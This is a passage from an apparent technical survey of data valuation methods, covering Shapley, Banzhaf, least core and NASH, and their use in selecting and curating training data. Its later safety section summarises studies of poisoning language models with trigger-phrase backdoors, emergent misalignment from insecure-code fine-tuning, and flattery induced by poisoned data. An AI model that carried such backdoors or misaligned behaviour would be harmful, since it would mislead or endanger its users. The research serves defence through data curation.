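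Li and Yu chose the best w for each dataset after seeing the results, which gives weighted Banzhaf values 21 attempts against one for each competitor. To choose w in advance, they propose a simple model of the noise with three numbers. The variance of a coalition's score is a product with one factor for each example in the dataset: b if the example is in the coalition and a if it is not. For the covariance between two coalitions' scores, the factor is c for each example that belongs to only one of them. If c is smaller than both a and b, the most robust semivalue is the weighted Banzhaf value with

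w = (a − c) / (a + b − 2c).

If a and b are equal, w is 0.5 and the result is Data Banzhaf. If larger coalitions have noisier scores, b exceeds a and w falls below 0.5. For example, a = 0.5, b = 1.5 and c = 0 give w = 0.25. "Most robust" here means having the smallest worst-case entropy, a measure of unpredictability, so the theorem doesn't show that the values are accurate.

The formula worked well in tests with artificial noise. With real training noise on two datasets, it gave a w of about 0.53, and the resulting rankings were the most consistent. These tests used only ten training examples, because fitting the noise model requires scores for every coalition. Li and Yu conclude that no semivalue is best in every setting and leave open how to find the best one for a realistic dataset.

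### Valuing data for one actual run

The methods so far try to average away the randomness of training. In-Run Data Shapley, the method in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, instead values data for the model that one particular run produced. The batches and other random choices have already happened, so the utility function is no longer random. It works as follows:

1. At each training step, record the current parameters and the batch of examples.
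2. For any subset of the batch, define utility as the fall in validation loss if only that subset had updated the parameters in this step.
3. Approximate this utility with a formula based on gradients, which show how the loss changes with small changes in the parameters.
4. Calculate each example's Shapley value for the step. Examples outside the batch get zero.
5. Add up each example's values over all steps, which linearity allows.

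In the simplest version, an example's value at a step is

η · ∇ℓ(validation) · ∇ℓ(example),

where η is the learning rate and each ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on that data at the current parameters. An example gets a positive value when its update also reduces the validation loss. On GPT-2, this approximation to the utility of a step was generally off by less than 10%, and a second-order version by less than 4%. With enough GPU memory, the simplest version runs as fast as ordinary training.

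Choosing the Shapley value makes very little difference in this version. Under the approximation, an example adds the same amount to every subset of the batch, so the Banzhaf value, leave-one-out and the least core would all give it the same score. The formula also matches that of TracIN-Ideal, an earlier attribution score that did not come from cooperative game theory. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) likewise groups In-Run Data Shapley with other methods that add up an example's effects along the path of training.

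Ordinary Data Shapley measures an example's average contribution to the models that the learning algorithm might produce, while In-Run Data Shapley measures its contribution to one of those models. In-Run Data Shapley calculates the contribution at each training step, starting from the parameters that the full dataset actually produced, and adds up the results. It doesn't account for how leaving out an example at one step would have changed all the later steps, so the total is not the effect of training without that example.

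The order of the data can therefore matter a lot. Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0 and should be 1, and the loss is half the squared distance from 1. Two identical examples arrive one after the other, and each moves the parameter halfway to 1. The first reduces the loss from 0.5 to 0.125 and the second reduces it to about 0.031, so their in-run values are 0.375 and 0.094. Ordinary Data Shapley gives each example 0.234, because it does not fix their order.

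*Data Shapley in One Training Run* found a related pattern in real language models. General text contributed relatively more early in training, whatever the later task, while text closer to the task mattered more towards the end. This is useful to someone investigating a particular model. But if the values set payments, two owners with the same data could receive different amounts because of a random shuffle. Averaging over several runs would reduce the difference but would require training the model several times.

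The method also needs the validation data before training starts, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out. A developer who discovers a new problem after training can't value the data for that problem unless they saved enough of the run to replay it.

### How uncertain is a data value?

Recent work estimates how uncertain data values are, though the uncertainty does not always come from training. Jia and Pei (2026), in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, consider owners who supply random samples from a larger source, such as a hospital that shares some of its records. A different sample would give a different Shapley value, so they derive the value's expectation and variance and develop ways to estimate both. A market could use these figures to judge whether one hospital's data are worth more than another's or only appear to be because of the sample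 drawn.

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* gives a formula for the main part of the mean squared error from sampling coalitions. It also proposes an estimator called EASE, which uses an initial batch of coalitions to decide which others to sample. EASE had lower errors than existing estimators for the same number of utility evaluations. The error formula describes the estimate's uncertainty only when the utilities are known exactly.

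An owner's value typically shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n as the number of owners, n, grows, so even a small error can be large relative to the value. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* guarantees in general that this relative error disappears as n grows if the number of sampled orders grows faster than n²/(log n)², which is about 21,000 for 1,000 owners. In a simulation, the estimates improved faster than this bound suggests, because contributions to large coalitions varied less. Training noise would weaken that advantage, because a model's score can vary between seeds even when an owner's true contribution is tiny.

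An analyst can include training noise in a confidence interval for a semivalue by repeating the whole valuation with new seeds and newly sampled coalitions. The spread of the results then reflects both training noise and sampling error. To compare two examples, the analyst should calculate the difference between their values in each run and use the spread of those differences, because errors in the two values may be correlated. Ten repeats take ten times as much compute as one, but they can show that a ranking is mostly noise before anyone uses it to pay contributors or delete data.

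## Can the values pick a good training set?

Even exact values may not pick a good training set. They divide the credit for the full dataset, whereas the goal of selecting k examples is to find the coalition S of size k with the highest utility U(S). There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 examples from 100, too many to try them all. The usual shortcut, the top-k rule, is to value every example once and keep the k with the highest values.

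The top-k rule picks the k examples with the highest values, which maximizes the sum of their values, so it assumes that a subset's utility rises with that sum. The efficiency axiom makes the values in the full dataset add up to its utility, but no axiom requires anything similar for smaller sets. Clinic A, for example, has a Shapley value of 18, but its data alone has a utility of 20.

### Three clients with equal values

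*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which this assumption fails. Three clients hold training data, and the validation examples come in equal numbers from three sources, A, B and C. A model gets a source's validation examples right if it has trained on data from that source. Utility is the share of validation examples the model gets right.

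In one version of the game, client 1 has data from A, client 2 from B and client 3 from C. In the other, clients 1 and 2 have identical data from A and B, and client 3 again has data from C.

| Coalition | Separate data | Copied data |
|---|---|---|
| Client 1 alone | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Client 2 alone | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Client 3 alone | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Clients 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Clients 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
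| Clients 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Every client has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both versions. With copied data, client 1 adds 2/3 if it arrives before client 2 and nothing if it arrives later, which averages 1/3. Client 3 always adds 1/3.

Someone who can use only two clients needs to know whether the data is separate or copied. Any pair works if the data is separate, but choosing clients 1 and 2 is a mistake if it is copied, because a model trained on data from client 3 and either of them would get everything right. The Shapley values can't be used to detect this mistake.

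The other rules give these values when the data are copied:

| Rule | Clients 1 and 2, each | Client 3 | Picks the best single client? | Picks the best pair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Shapley | 1/3 | 1/3 | tie | tie |
| Data Banzhaf | 1/3 | 1/3 | tie | tie |
| Least core | 1/3 | 1/3 | tie | tie |
| Beta(16,1) | 0.63 | 0.33 | yes | no |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1/3 | no | yes |

Data Banzhaf and the least core also give each client 1/3 when the data are separate. However, the least core's subsidy is 0 for separate data and 1/3 for copied data. A positive subsidy shows that some coalition receives less than its worth, but the clients' values still don't show which clients overlap.

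Beta(16,1) mostly measures what a client adds to very little data, so it gives the right first purchase but the wrong second one. Leave-one-out has the opposite problem because it measures what a client adds to all the other clients' data. It gives A and B zero because they hold the same data, so dropping every client with a zero would remove both copies and cut accuracy from 1 to 1/3. Dropping one copy and then recalculating would avoid this, because the remaining copy's value would rise to 2/3.

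### Many games share one set of values

Wang and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Suppose an analyst knows only the Shapley values and has to decide whether subset S₂ has a higher utility than subset S₁. Any decision procedure has two success rates, which are how often it is right when S₂ is better and how often it is right when S₂ isn't. The worst-case values of these two rates over all utility functions add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin also achieves.

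The reason is that many different games produce the same values. With 20 players, a utility function consists of about a million scores, and the Shapley value reduces them to 20.

One can construct such games from the axioms. Let T be a group of at least two players, and give a coalition a score of 1 if it contains exactly one member of T, and 0 otherwise. As in the proof of Shapley's theorem, players outside T get zero and members of T get equal values. The full dataset scores 0 because it contains more than one member of T, so by efficiency those equal values must also be zero. By linearity, adding any multiple of this game to any other game leaves every Shapley value unchanged.

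The three-client example works this way, because the game with copied data is the game with separate data plus one third of the game in which T consists of clients 1 and 2. With three or more players, a suitable T and a large enough multiple can put either of two different subsets ahead, if neither is empty or the full dataset.

Wang and colleagues extend the result to other semivalues, including Data Banzhaf and leave-one-out, but they overlook an exception. When the task is to delete exactly one example, leave-one-out values rank the possible remaining sets perfectly, because U(N∖{i}) is U(N) minus the value of i.

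The theorem is less worrying than it sounds because it allows utility functions that no learning algorithm would produce, with scores as large as the proof requires. If scores must lie between 0 and 1, extreme values can be very informative. For example, a player with a Shapley value of 1 must raise the score from 0 to 1 in every coalition it joins, so this one value determines the score of every coalition. But values in large datasets are far from this extreme, and the three-client example requires only ordinary accuracies.

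*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* argues that real utility functions come from particular datasets and models, so a negative result about arbitrary utility functions need not apply to them. Analysts also tend to have more information than the values alone. Unless a shortcut such as the nearest-neighbour formula is available, they have already trained models on thousands of subsets to compute the values, and the scores of those models are direct evidence about which subsets are good.

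### When the top-k rule works

The rule does work when a dataset mixes clean examples with bad (for instance, mislabelled) ones. Wang and colleagues assume that replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers the utility of any coalition. They prove that if there are k clean examples, the top-k rule selects exactly those, and no other set of k examples has higher utility. No other set can have higher utility because swapping its bad examples for clean ones, one at a time, turns it into the clean set without ever lowering the utility.

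This guarantee holds only for that value of k. If 800 of 1,000 examples are clean and the budget is 100, the top-k rule will avoid the bad examples but may choose 100 clean ones that all teach the model the same thing.

The rule works for every k if the utility function has the form

U(S) = f(w₀ + Σ wᵢ), with the sum running over the examples i in S,

where each example has a fixed weight wᵢ and f is an increasing function. Wang and colleagues call this a monotonically transformed modular function. An example with a larger weight is at least as useful as one with a smaller weight in any company, so it also has at least as high a Shapley value. The same reasoning covers every semivalue that gives some weight to every coalition size. Efficiency plays no part in it, so this result is no reason to prefer Data Shapley to Data Banzhaf.

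The function f can flatten out, so the form allows for diminishing returns, but those returns can depend only on the total weight, not on which examples overlap. The game with copied data doesn't fit this form. Client 1 alone beats client 3 alone, so client 1 would need a larger weight, yet client 2 does better with client 3 than with client 1.

In a kernel classifier, each training example votes on the label, with a weight that depends on its similarity to the example being classified. For a single validation example, this classifier fits the form, because each vote counts for or against the correct label and the prediction is right if the total is at least zero. Accuracy over a whole validation set is an average of many such functions, each with its own weights, and usually doesn't have this form.

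Another guarantee applies when adding data never lowers utility and has diminishing returns. According to *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, Chi and colleagues proved in 2025 that the top-k set then achieves at least (1 − c)² of the best possible utility. The curvature c is the largest fraction of its initial contribution that any example loses when it is added to the rest of the dataset instead of to the empty set. The guarantee is 81% if that largest loss is a tenth and 25% if it is half. An exact duplicate adds nothing to the rest of the dataset, so it makes c equal to 1 and the guarantee zero. In large training sets, most examples add almost nothing to the rest of the data, so the guarantee will rarely be useful in practice.

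### The label-flipping experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the top-k rule with logistic regression on several datasets, flipping different shares of the labels. They estimated Data Shapley from 40,000 coalition scores. For comparison, they drew 50,000 random subsets of each size and recorded the average and best scores.

On the original data, the top-k sets were slightly better than the average random subset in some cases and worse in others. They were far below the best random subset. When many labels were wrong, Data Shapley came close to or beat the best of the 50,000 random subsets. This fits the theorem about clean and bad examples and suggests that much of Data Shapley's reputation for selecting data comes from its ability to find wrong labels.

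On the original data, trying random subsets and keeping the best one would have found a higher-scoring set than Data Shapley did, with about as much computation. This comparison overstates the advantage of random search, however, because the experiment measured performance on the same validation set that defined the utility, and the best of 50,000 scores on one validation set is partly luck.

Wang and colleagues propose predicting whether the top-k rule will work by fitting a function of the form above to coalition scores the analyst already has, then dividing the fit's mean squared error by the variance of the scores. To test this, they created 200 versions of each dataset with between 0% and 50% of the labels flipped, and selected between 10% and 70% of the examples. The better the fit, the closer the top-k set came to the best subset found. Results varied widely when the fit was poor,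 because a good fit is sufficient for the rule to work but not necessary.

The 200 versions of a dataset differ only in their flipped labels, so the fit may partly measure how many labels are wrong. Someone who already knows their labels are noisy might learn little from it. Wang and colleagues are also less confident about using the fit to compare datasets from different domains.

They offer a theorem on when a good fit exists. Take a random subset S and create a similar subset S′ by changing each example's membership with probability (1 − ρ)/2. If cor is the correlation between the utilities of S and S′, the relative error of the best fit is at most

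(1 − cor) / (1 − ρ²).

The bound is too weak to show that a fit is good, though the idea is sensible. Even for a purely additive utility function, where the true error is zero, cor equals ρ and the bound is 1/(1 + ρ), which is always more than one half. No other utility function has a higher correlation, so the bound is at least one half for every dataset.

### Values for each validation example

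*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* proposes a repair called NASH, short for "Non-linear Aggregation of SHapley-informative components". It starts from the observation that one number can't describe what an example is good at. Two examples with the same value may help with the same validation cases or with completely different ones. NASH therefore keeps a separate value for each validation example:

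1. For each validation example v, define a utility function u_v that is 1 if the model classifies v correctly and 0 otherwise. Calculate every training example's Shapley value under it.
2. Start with an empty selection M.
3. For each remaining candidate, add up the values under u_v of the candidate and everything in M. Call the sum s_v, and calculate −Σ exp(−λ · s_v) over all validation examples.
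4. Add the candidate with the highest result to M, and repeat until M has k members.

The analyst chooses λ, which must be positive. The exponential makes improvements count most for validation examples that the selection doesn't yet cover, and very little for those whose sum is already high. Computing separate values requires no extra training runs, because each trained model already gives a prediction for every validation example.

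In the three-client game with copied data, the values for each source are:

| Client | Source A | Source B | Source C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

The averages are equal, but the rows show which clients overlap. With λ = 1 and each source counted once, client 1 or 2 alone scores −2.21 and client 3 alone scores −2.37, so NASH first picks one of the copies. Adding client 3 then raises the score to −1.58, compared with −1.74 for the other copy. NASH therefore finds both the best single client and the best pair, as it does for any positive λ.

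If step 3 just added up the values, linearity would bring back the ordinary Data Shapley values and the top-k rule. Averaging across validation examples hides the overlap. NASH also treats identical players differently once it has chosen one of them. A buyer with a limited budget needs this, but using the order of selection to set payments would violate symmetry.

The theoretical case for NASH assumes that a training example never helps the prediction on a validation example v in one coalition and harms it in another. Under this assumption, a model trained on a selection with a high enough sum s_v probably classifies v correctly. On the Wind dataset, the median training example violated the assumption in about 0.025% of sampled contributions. This low rate overstates how well the assumption holds, because most additions don't change a given prediction, and those count as consistent.

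The paper tests NASH on logistic regression with 200 training examples, and on the language models BERT and Llama-2-7B with thousands of examples from tasks such as classifying film reviews. In the main experiments without added noise, NASH beat random selection and the top-k rule at every selection size. Flipping labels helped Data Shapley, as in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, but NASH still did better. NASH also improved selection with Data Banzhaf and Beta Shapley.

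Rules that favour small coalitions, such as Beta(4,1), worked well within NASH when the budget was small. Rules that favour large coalitions, such as Beta(1,4), did poorly even with large budgets, which the paper attributes to bad choices early on. Data Shapley was the best overall. This is a practical reason, independent of fairness, to weight coalition sizes equally when the budget isn't known in advance.

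The experiments measure success by validation accuracy, which NASH is also designed to maximise. A method that tailors its choices to individual validation examples could gain less on new data. A greedy search that repeatedly adds whichever example most improves the actual accuracy would also be worth comparing, because it takes less computation. For the logistic regressions, it would need at most 20,100 training runs to order all 200 examples, whereas 500 random orders of those examples require 100,000. The greedy search might choose poorly at the start, when there is too little data to train on, but it wouldn't need data values.

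### Removal tests with the least core

Researchers often compare valuation methods by removing examples in order of value and retraining. Removing the lowest-valued examples first should keep accuracy high, and removing the highest-valued first should make it fall quickly. Only the test that removes the lowest-valued examples first resembles selection, because it keeps the examples that the top-k rule would choose.

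Yan and Procaccia used logistic regression to run both tests on 200 synthetic examples and on 600 photographs of dogs and fish. They allowed each method between 5,000 and 50,000 coalition scores. The least core did significantly better than the Shapley estimates on the synthetic data and slightly better on the photographs. They found this notable because the least core values groups, while the tests rank individual examples and should therefore favour the Shapley value.

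However, the tests compared estimates made under a tight budget, not the exact values. On the synthetic data, truncated Monte Carlo sampling needed 2.17 million scores to settle, and even the largest budget allowed only about 2% of that. An analyst with limited computing power may find the comparison useful, but it can't show that the least core's axioms suit selection better.

In their 2023 replication, Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado removed the lowest-valued examples first and found that no method was clearly best on the synthetic data. On the photographs, the methods differed by about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. The least core was better at finding the most valuable examples, but only by about half a percentage point on the photographs, where truncated Monte Carlo sampling beat it at the smallest budget.

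Leave-one-out performed about as well as the game-theoretic methods on the synthetic data, although it needs far fewer training runs. According to the replication, this suggests that the synthetic data may be a poor test. The replication recommends some version of the Shapley value for finding outliers, and perhaps the least core for finding especially useful examples.

### Data that do harm only in good company

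*Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026) examines contextual distractors, which are players that help a little in most coalitions but do serious harm in a few valuable ones. The least core should have an advantage with such players.

In their example, four useful players add 6, 8, 12 and 14 points, and two distractors add 5 each. If all four useful players are present without a distractor, they earn a bonus of 60. The useful players therefore score 100 on their own, while all six players together score only 50.

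The table shows each rule's values and the utility of two selections based on them. One selection drops every player with a negative value, and the other keeps the three players with the highest values.

| Rule | Useful players | Distractors | Utility without negative values | Utility of the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Shapley | 7, 9, 13, 15 | 3, 3 | 50 | 34 |
| Leave-one-out | 6, 8, 12, 14 | 5, 5 | 50 | 34 |
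| Egalitarian least core | 17.5 each | −10, −10 | 100 | 26 to 34 |
| Nucleolus | 13.5, 15.5, 19.5, 21.5 | −10, −10 | 100 | 34 |

Data Shapley ranks the players well enough to pick the best three or the best four, but it gives the distractors positive values, so it provides no reason to drop them. Leave-one-out doesn't detect the harm the distractors cause, because removing only one of them doesn't restore the bonus. The least core detects it through the constraint on the four useful players. Those four could score 100 as a group without the distractors, and the subsidy is 30, so they must receive at least 70. Only 50 points are available, so the distractors receive at most −20 in total.

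The egalitarian least core then gives all four useful players the same payoff, so it provides no basis for choosing among them, whereas the nucleolus preserves their order. Using the first least-core solution the software finds can be worse. In this game, Kera and colleagues report one that gives the distractors 5 and −25, so dropping players with negative values would keep one distractor and lose the bonus.

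*Seeing Through Distractions* shows more generally that a group's least-core payoff can't exceed the utility lost by removing the whole group, plus the subsidy. When a group's average contribution falls as coalitions grow and ends up negative, semivalues that put enough weight on small coalitions give the group more credit than this limit allows. The paper's experiments use image regions, so they don't show how often this happens with training data.

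Because the nucleolus is so expensive to compute, Kera and colleagues propose an approximation, the entropic least core. Instead of minimising the largest shortfall directly, it minimises

η · log Σ exp((U(S) − x(S)) / η), with the sum running over all coalitions except the empty and full ones.

Here x(S) is the total payoff to S, and η is a positive number. The sum depends mostly on the coalitions with the largest shortfalls, and more so as η shrinks. Each η gives exactly one payoff vector, which approaches the nucleolus as η approaches zero.

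In 60 artificial games with 10 or 14 players, the egalitarian and entropic least cores both ranked every distractor at the bottom when they used all coalitions. Data Shapley scored 0.79 on a measure where 1 means a perfect ranking of the distractors. With a random 10% of coalitions, the scores fell to 0.88 for the egalitarian least core, 0.86 for the entropic least core and 0.55 for Data Shapley. This problem is much worse with training data, because 50,000 coalitions are a tiny fraction of the 2²⁰⁰ that 200 examples can form.

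Kera and colleagues also repeated Yan and Procaccia's removal tests, averaging accuracy while removing up to 35% of the data. The table shows the entropic least core's average accuracy minus Data Shapley's, in percentage points. The entropic least core did better if the difference is negative when the best data are removed first, or positive when the worst data are removed first.

| Coalition scores | Synthetic, best first | Synthetic, worst first | Photographs, best first | Photographs, worst first |
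|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | −3.31 | +0.08 | −0.40 | +0.01 |
| 10,000 | −4.65 | +0.47 | −0.36 | +0.04 |
| 25,000 | −4.29 | +0.73 | −0.59 | +0.09 |
| 50,000 | −3.19 | +0.38 | −0.35 | +0.33 |

The larger gains are all in best-first removal, which agrees with the replication's finding that the least core is better at identifying the most useful examples. In worst-first removal, the gain is always below one point, and with 5,000 scores the confidence intervals include zero on both datasets. The entropic version gains at most 0.21 points over the egalitarian least core in worst-first removal. The tests also always keep at least 65% of the data, so they don't show how well the values would pick a small training set from a large pool, where overlap between the chosen examples matters most.

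## Do the axioms describe how data makes a model unsafe?

Safety curation adds a limit on harm to the selection problem. Let H(S) be the harm from a model trained on the data S, for example the percentage of test prompts that get a dangerous answer. A curator looks for a set R to remove from the full dataset N so that H(N∖R) falls below an acceptable level, while losing as little useful data as possible. Data Shapley can use H as its utility function, in which case a high value means that a data point contributes more to harm. But the values divide up H(N), and the curator needs to know H(N∖R), the harm that remains after the removal.

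### A threshold of 250 documents

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 interchangeable harmful documents. The harm appears in full (H = 1) if at least 250 of them are present, and not at all (H = 0) otherwise. No other document in the corpus affects H.

Suppose a model's harm rises from 0 to 1 once its training data includes 250 of 1,000 harmful documents. Data Shapley adds the documents in random order, and a document adds harm only if it is the 250th harmful one, so each has a value of 1/1,000. Each leave-one-out value is zero, because the other 999 are enough to make the model unsafe. The Banzhaf value is the probability that a random subset of the other 999 contains exactly 249 documents, which is C(999, 249)/2⁹⁹⁹, or about 2 × 10⁻⁵⁹. This probability is tiny because a random subset usually contains about 500 documents, and 249 is almost 16 standard deviations below that.

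If the curator removes 750 documents, the harm does not fall at all, but removing one more ends it. Someone who added up the Shapley values of those 750 documents would expect their removal to cut the harm by 75%.

The values also give little idea of how many documents have to go. The table varies the threshold and keeps everything else the same.

| Documents needed for harm | Documents to remove | Data Shapley | Leave-one-out | Data Banzhaf |
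|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0 | 2 × 10⁻³⁰¹ |
| 250 | 751 | 0.001 | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁵⁹ |
| 500 | 501 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 751 | 250 | 0.001 | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁵⁹ |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻³⁰¹ |

Efficiency and symmetry determine the values in the Shapley column, as they did for the copier's interchangeable accounts, so those values don't depend on the threshold. The egalitarian least core would give the same values. Data Banzhaf values do change with the threshold, but they are the same for thresholds of 250 and 751.

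Recalculating the values after every removal is of limited help. When 250 documents are left, each document's Shapley value has risen only to 1/250, while its leave-one-out value has risen from 0 to 1.

A measure from the study of causation works better here. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a factor's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that factor. In a vote of 1,001 to 0, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives each voter a degree of 1/501, because 500 others would have to switch sides first. Each document in the threshold game has a degree of 1/751, and the denominator is the number of documents to remove. The degrees add up to about 1.33, which violates efficiency, but a curator doesn't need blame to add up to a fixed total. However, finding k generally means searching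 for the smallest effective removal, which is the curator's original problem.

### Do real models have thresholds?

The number 250 comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The training text included 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250.

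The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents fell from 0.0035% of the training text to 0.00016%. The extra clean text made almost no difference to the harm. Clean documents were therefore close to null players for this type of harm, and the null player axiom treats them correctly. A curator who tracked the percentage of bad data would have wrongly concluded that the largest models were much safer.

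Souly and colleagues tested only three amounts in these runs, so their results place the change between 100 and 250 documents but don't show how sharp it is. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) also found a jump at around 250 examples, in a model's tendency to flatter its users. But 250 isn't a general safety limit. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that the larger of two models in the same family needed fewer poisoned examples.

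Other damage grows smoothly. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text when a share ε of their training text was corrupted. The damage followed a power law, roughly C · εᵃ, with no threshold.

But smooth damage need not be additive. In their theoretical model, the exponent a is q/(q + 2) in one regime and 2 − 2/q in another, where data are abundant. A smaller q means that extreme examples are more common. For q = 3, the exponents are 0.6 and 1.33, so removing half of the corrupted text would undo about 34% of the damage in the first regime and 60% in the second. Adding up equal Shapley values would give an estimate of 50% in both.

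### Averages and worst cases

Linearity suits a harm score that averages over test prompts, but a curator may care more about the worst case, because an attacker will choose whichever attack works best.

Suppose document A raises the success rate of one attack by 30 points, and document B does the same for a different attack. With both documents in the dataset, the average increase across the two attacks is 30 points, and so is the worst-case increase. Removing A halves the average but leaves the worst case unchanged. Each document has a Shapley value of 15 points in either game, so the values don't show that a partial clean-up lowers only the average.

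Linearity still holds for the worst case as a mathematical statement, but it is less useful. An analyst who has values for each attack can average them to get the values for the average score. For the worst case there is only a weaker rule, which *Axiomatizations for the Shapley-Shubik power index for games* (2020) calls the transfer property:

φᵢ(max(u, v)) + φᵢ(min(u, v)) = φᵢ(u) + φᵢ(v).

The larger and the smaller of two numbers add up to their sum, so by linearity the values for the worst case and the values for the minimum add up to the values for the two attacks. To get the worst-case values, the analyst also needs the values for the minimum, which the separate results for each attack don't provide.

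A hard limit raises a similar problem. Suppose three documents add 4, 3 and 3 points of harm, and the limit is 5. If the utility is total harm, their values are 4, 3 and 3. If the utility is instead 1 when the model exceeds the limit and 0 when it doesn't, each document has a value of 1/3, because any two together exceed the limit and no single one does. To stay within the limit, the curator has to remove two documents and can choose the two that are least useful for other purposes.

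*An Axiomatization of the Shapley-Shubik Index for Interval Decisions* (2019) notes that combining pass/fail games almost never gives another pass/fail game. For such games, game theorists therefore replace linearity with the transfer property, and the Shapley value is again the only rule that satisfies all the axioms. The axioms can therefore handle a hard limit, but they only divide responsibility for exceeding it.

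Experiments with language models show that the average and the worst case can be far apart. Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure computer code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, then varied the share of bad examples in a dataset of 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the examples were bad health advice, or 75% were insecure code.

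When only 5% of the examples were bad, the misalignment score was zero, but an internal feature that Wang and colleagues associate with a "toxic persona" was already more active. If the misalignment score is the utility function, bad examples look like null players in every dataset where they are rare.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned. When the questions asked for answers in a format that resembled the code data, the rate rose to 25.0%. It was still 22.3% in that format when insecure code made up 20% of the training data. If such prompts made up 1% of a test, a 25% misalignment rate on them would add only a quarter of a percentage point to the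 overall rate.

On some individual questions, the rate peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell, and the confidence intervals for the peak and the trough didn't overlap.

On standard questions, Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment at 75% insecure code, while Dubiński and colleagues found almost none at 90%. The two studies used different harmless data and different graders. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that misalignment rates are sensitive to the choice of judge and scoring threshold, so a curator's estimate of how much insecure code it takes to cause harm may depend partly on the test.

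The order of training also matters, but a coalition is an unordered set. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated misalignment on their test by fine-tuning the misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations were still misaligned on prompts that resembled the code data. An analyst can build a fixed schedule into the training rule, but the values then apply only to that schedule.

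### Clean data can get half the blame

Symmetry gives an odd result when clean data activate harmful data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a small language model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a prompt contained a certain cue. Neither this model nor one trained only on clean examples did so. But a model trained on the poisoned examples together with 100,000 clean ones answered in German to 72% of the prompts with the cue.

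If each group of examples is one player, the two groups are interchangeable, because neither has any effect without the other. Data Shapley and Data Banzhaf therefore give each group 36 points, and leave-one-out gives each 72. Dividing each group's points by its number of examples would make a poisoned example look 20 times worse than a clean one, but only because there are fewer poisoned examples.

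Removing either group would stop the behaviour, but a curator has good reason to remove the poisoned one. The clean data are useful for other things, and if the poisoned data stay, the next batch of clean data could activate them. Neither reason affects H.

Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the cue always appears with the same kind of task, so the model can't separate their effects and attributes the hidden behaviour mostly to the task. Clean examples contain the task without the hidden behaviour, so adding them leads the model to attribute the behaviour to the cue instead.

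The same pattern appeared with a more worrying behaviour. A model fine-tuned on examples of cheating, each with a prompt that encouraged cheating, gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of test questions under that prompt, compared with 4.3% for the original model. When only a fifth of the examples showed cheating and the rest were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%, but it was 4.5% under an ordinary prompt.

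This evidence comes mostly from two small models and from data that the researchers constructed. With enough poisoned examples, one of the models also learned the German behaviour without clean data. In other studies that Clarke and colleagues review, clean data either had no effect on poisoning or weakened it. A curator therefore can't assume that clean data are null players, or even that their effect always has the same sign.

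### Removing data on suspicion

The usefulness of the null player axiom depends on the test behind the utility function. Souly and colleagues also poisoned an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, and its accuracy on eight standard benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point. The poisoned documents have values close to zero if utility is benchmark accuracy or a safety score from a test that never includes the trigger phrase. Those values are correct for the chosen utility function, but they do not justify keeping the documents.

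*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies how to divide blame among agents who make decisions together. The paper adds a condition called Blackstone consistency, which requires that uncertainty about how the agents behaved never increase anyone's blame. It is named after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer.

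A curator can reasonably exclude data that is probably harmless, because a document doesn't suffer when someone deletes it. Suppose a batch of web pages from an unknown source would add 1 unit to the model's value, but there is a 2% chance that it contains poison that would reduce that value by 100 units. The expected loss from poison is 2 units, which is more than the batch would add, so it makes sense to leave it out. An otherwise identical batch from a trusted source could stay.

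A curator who rejects data on suspicion treats equal contributions unequally, which would be a problem if the values set payments. An honest contributor whose data the curator rejects may deserve compensation, but whether to pay them is a separate decision from whether to train on their data.

### When toxic data make a model safer

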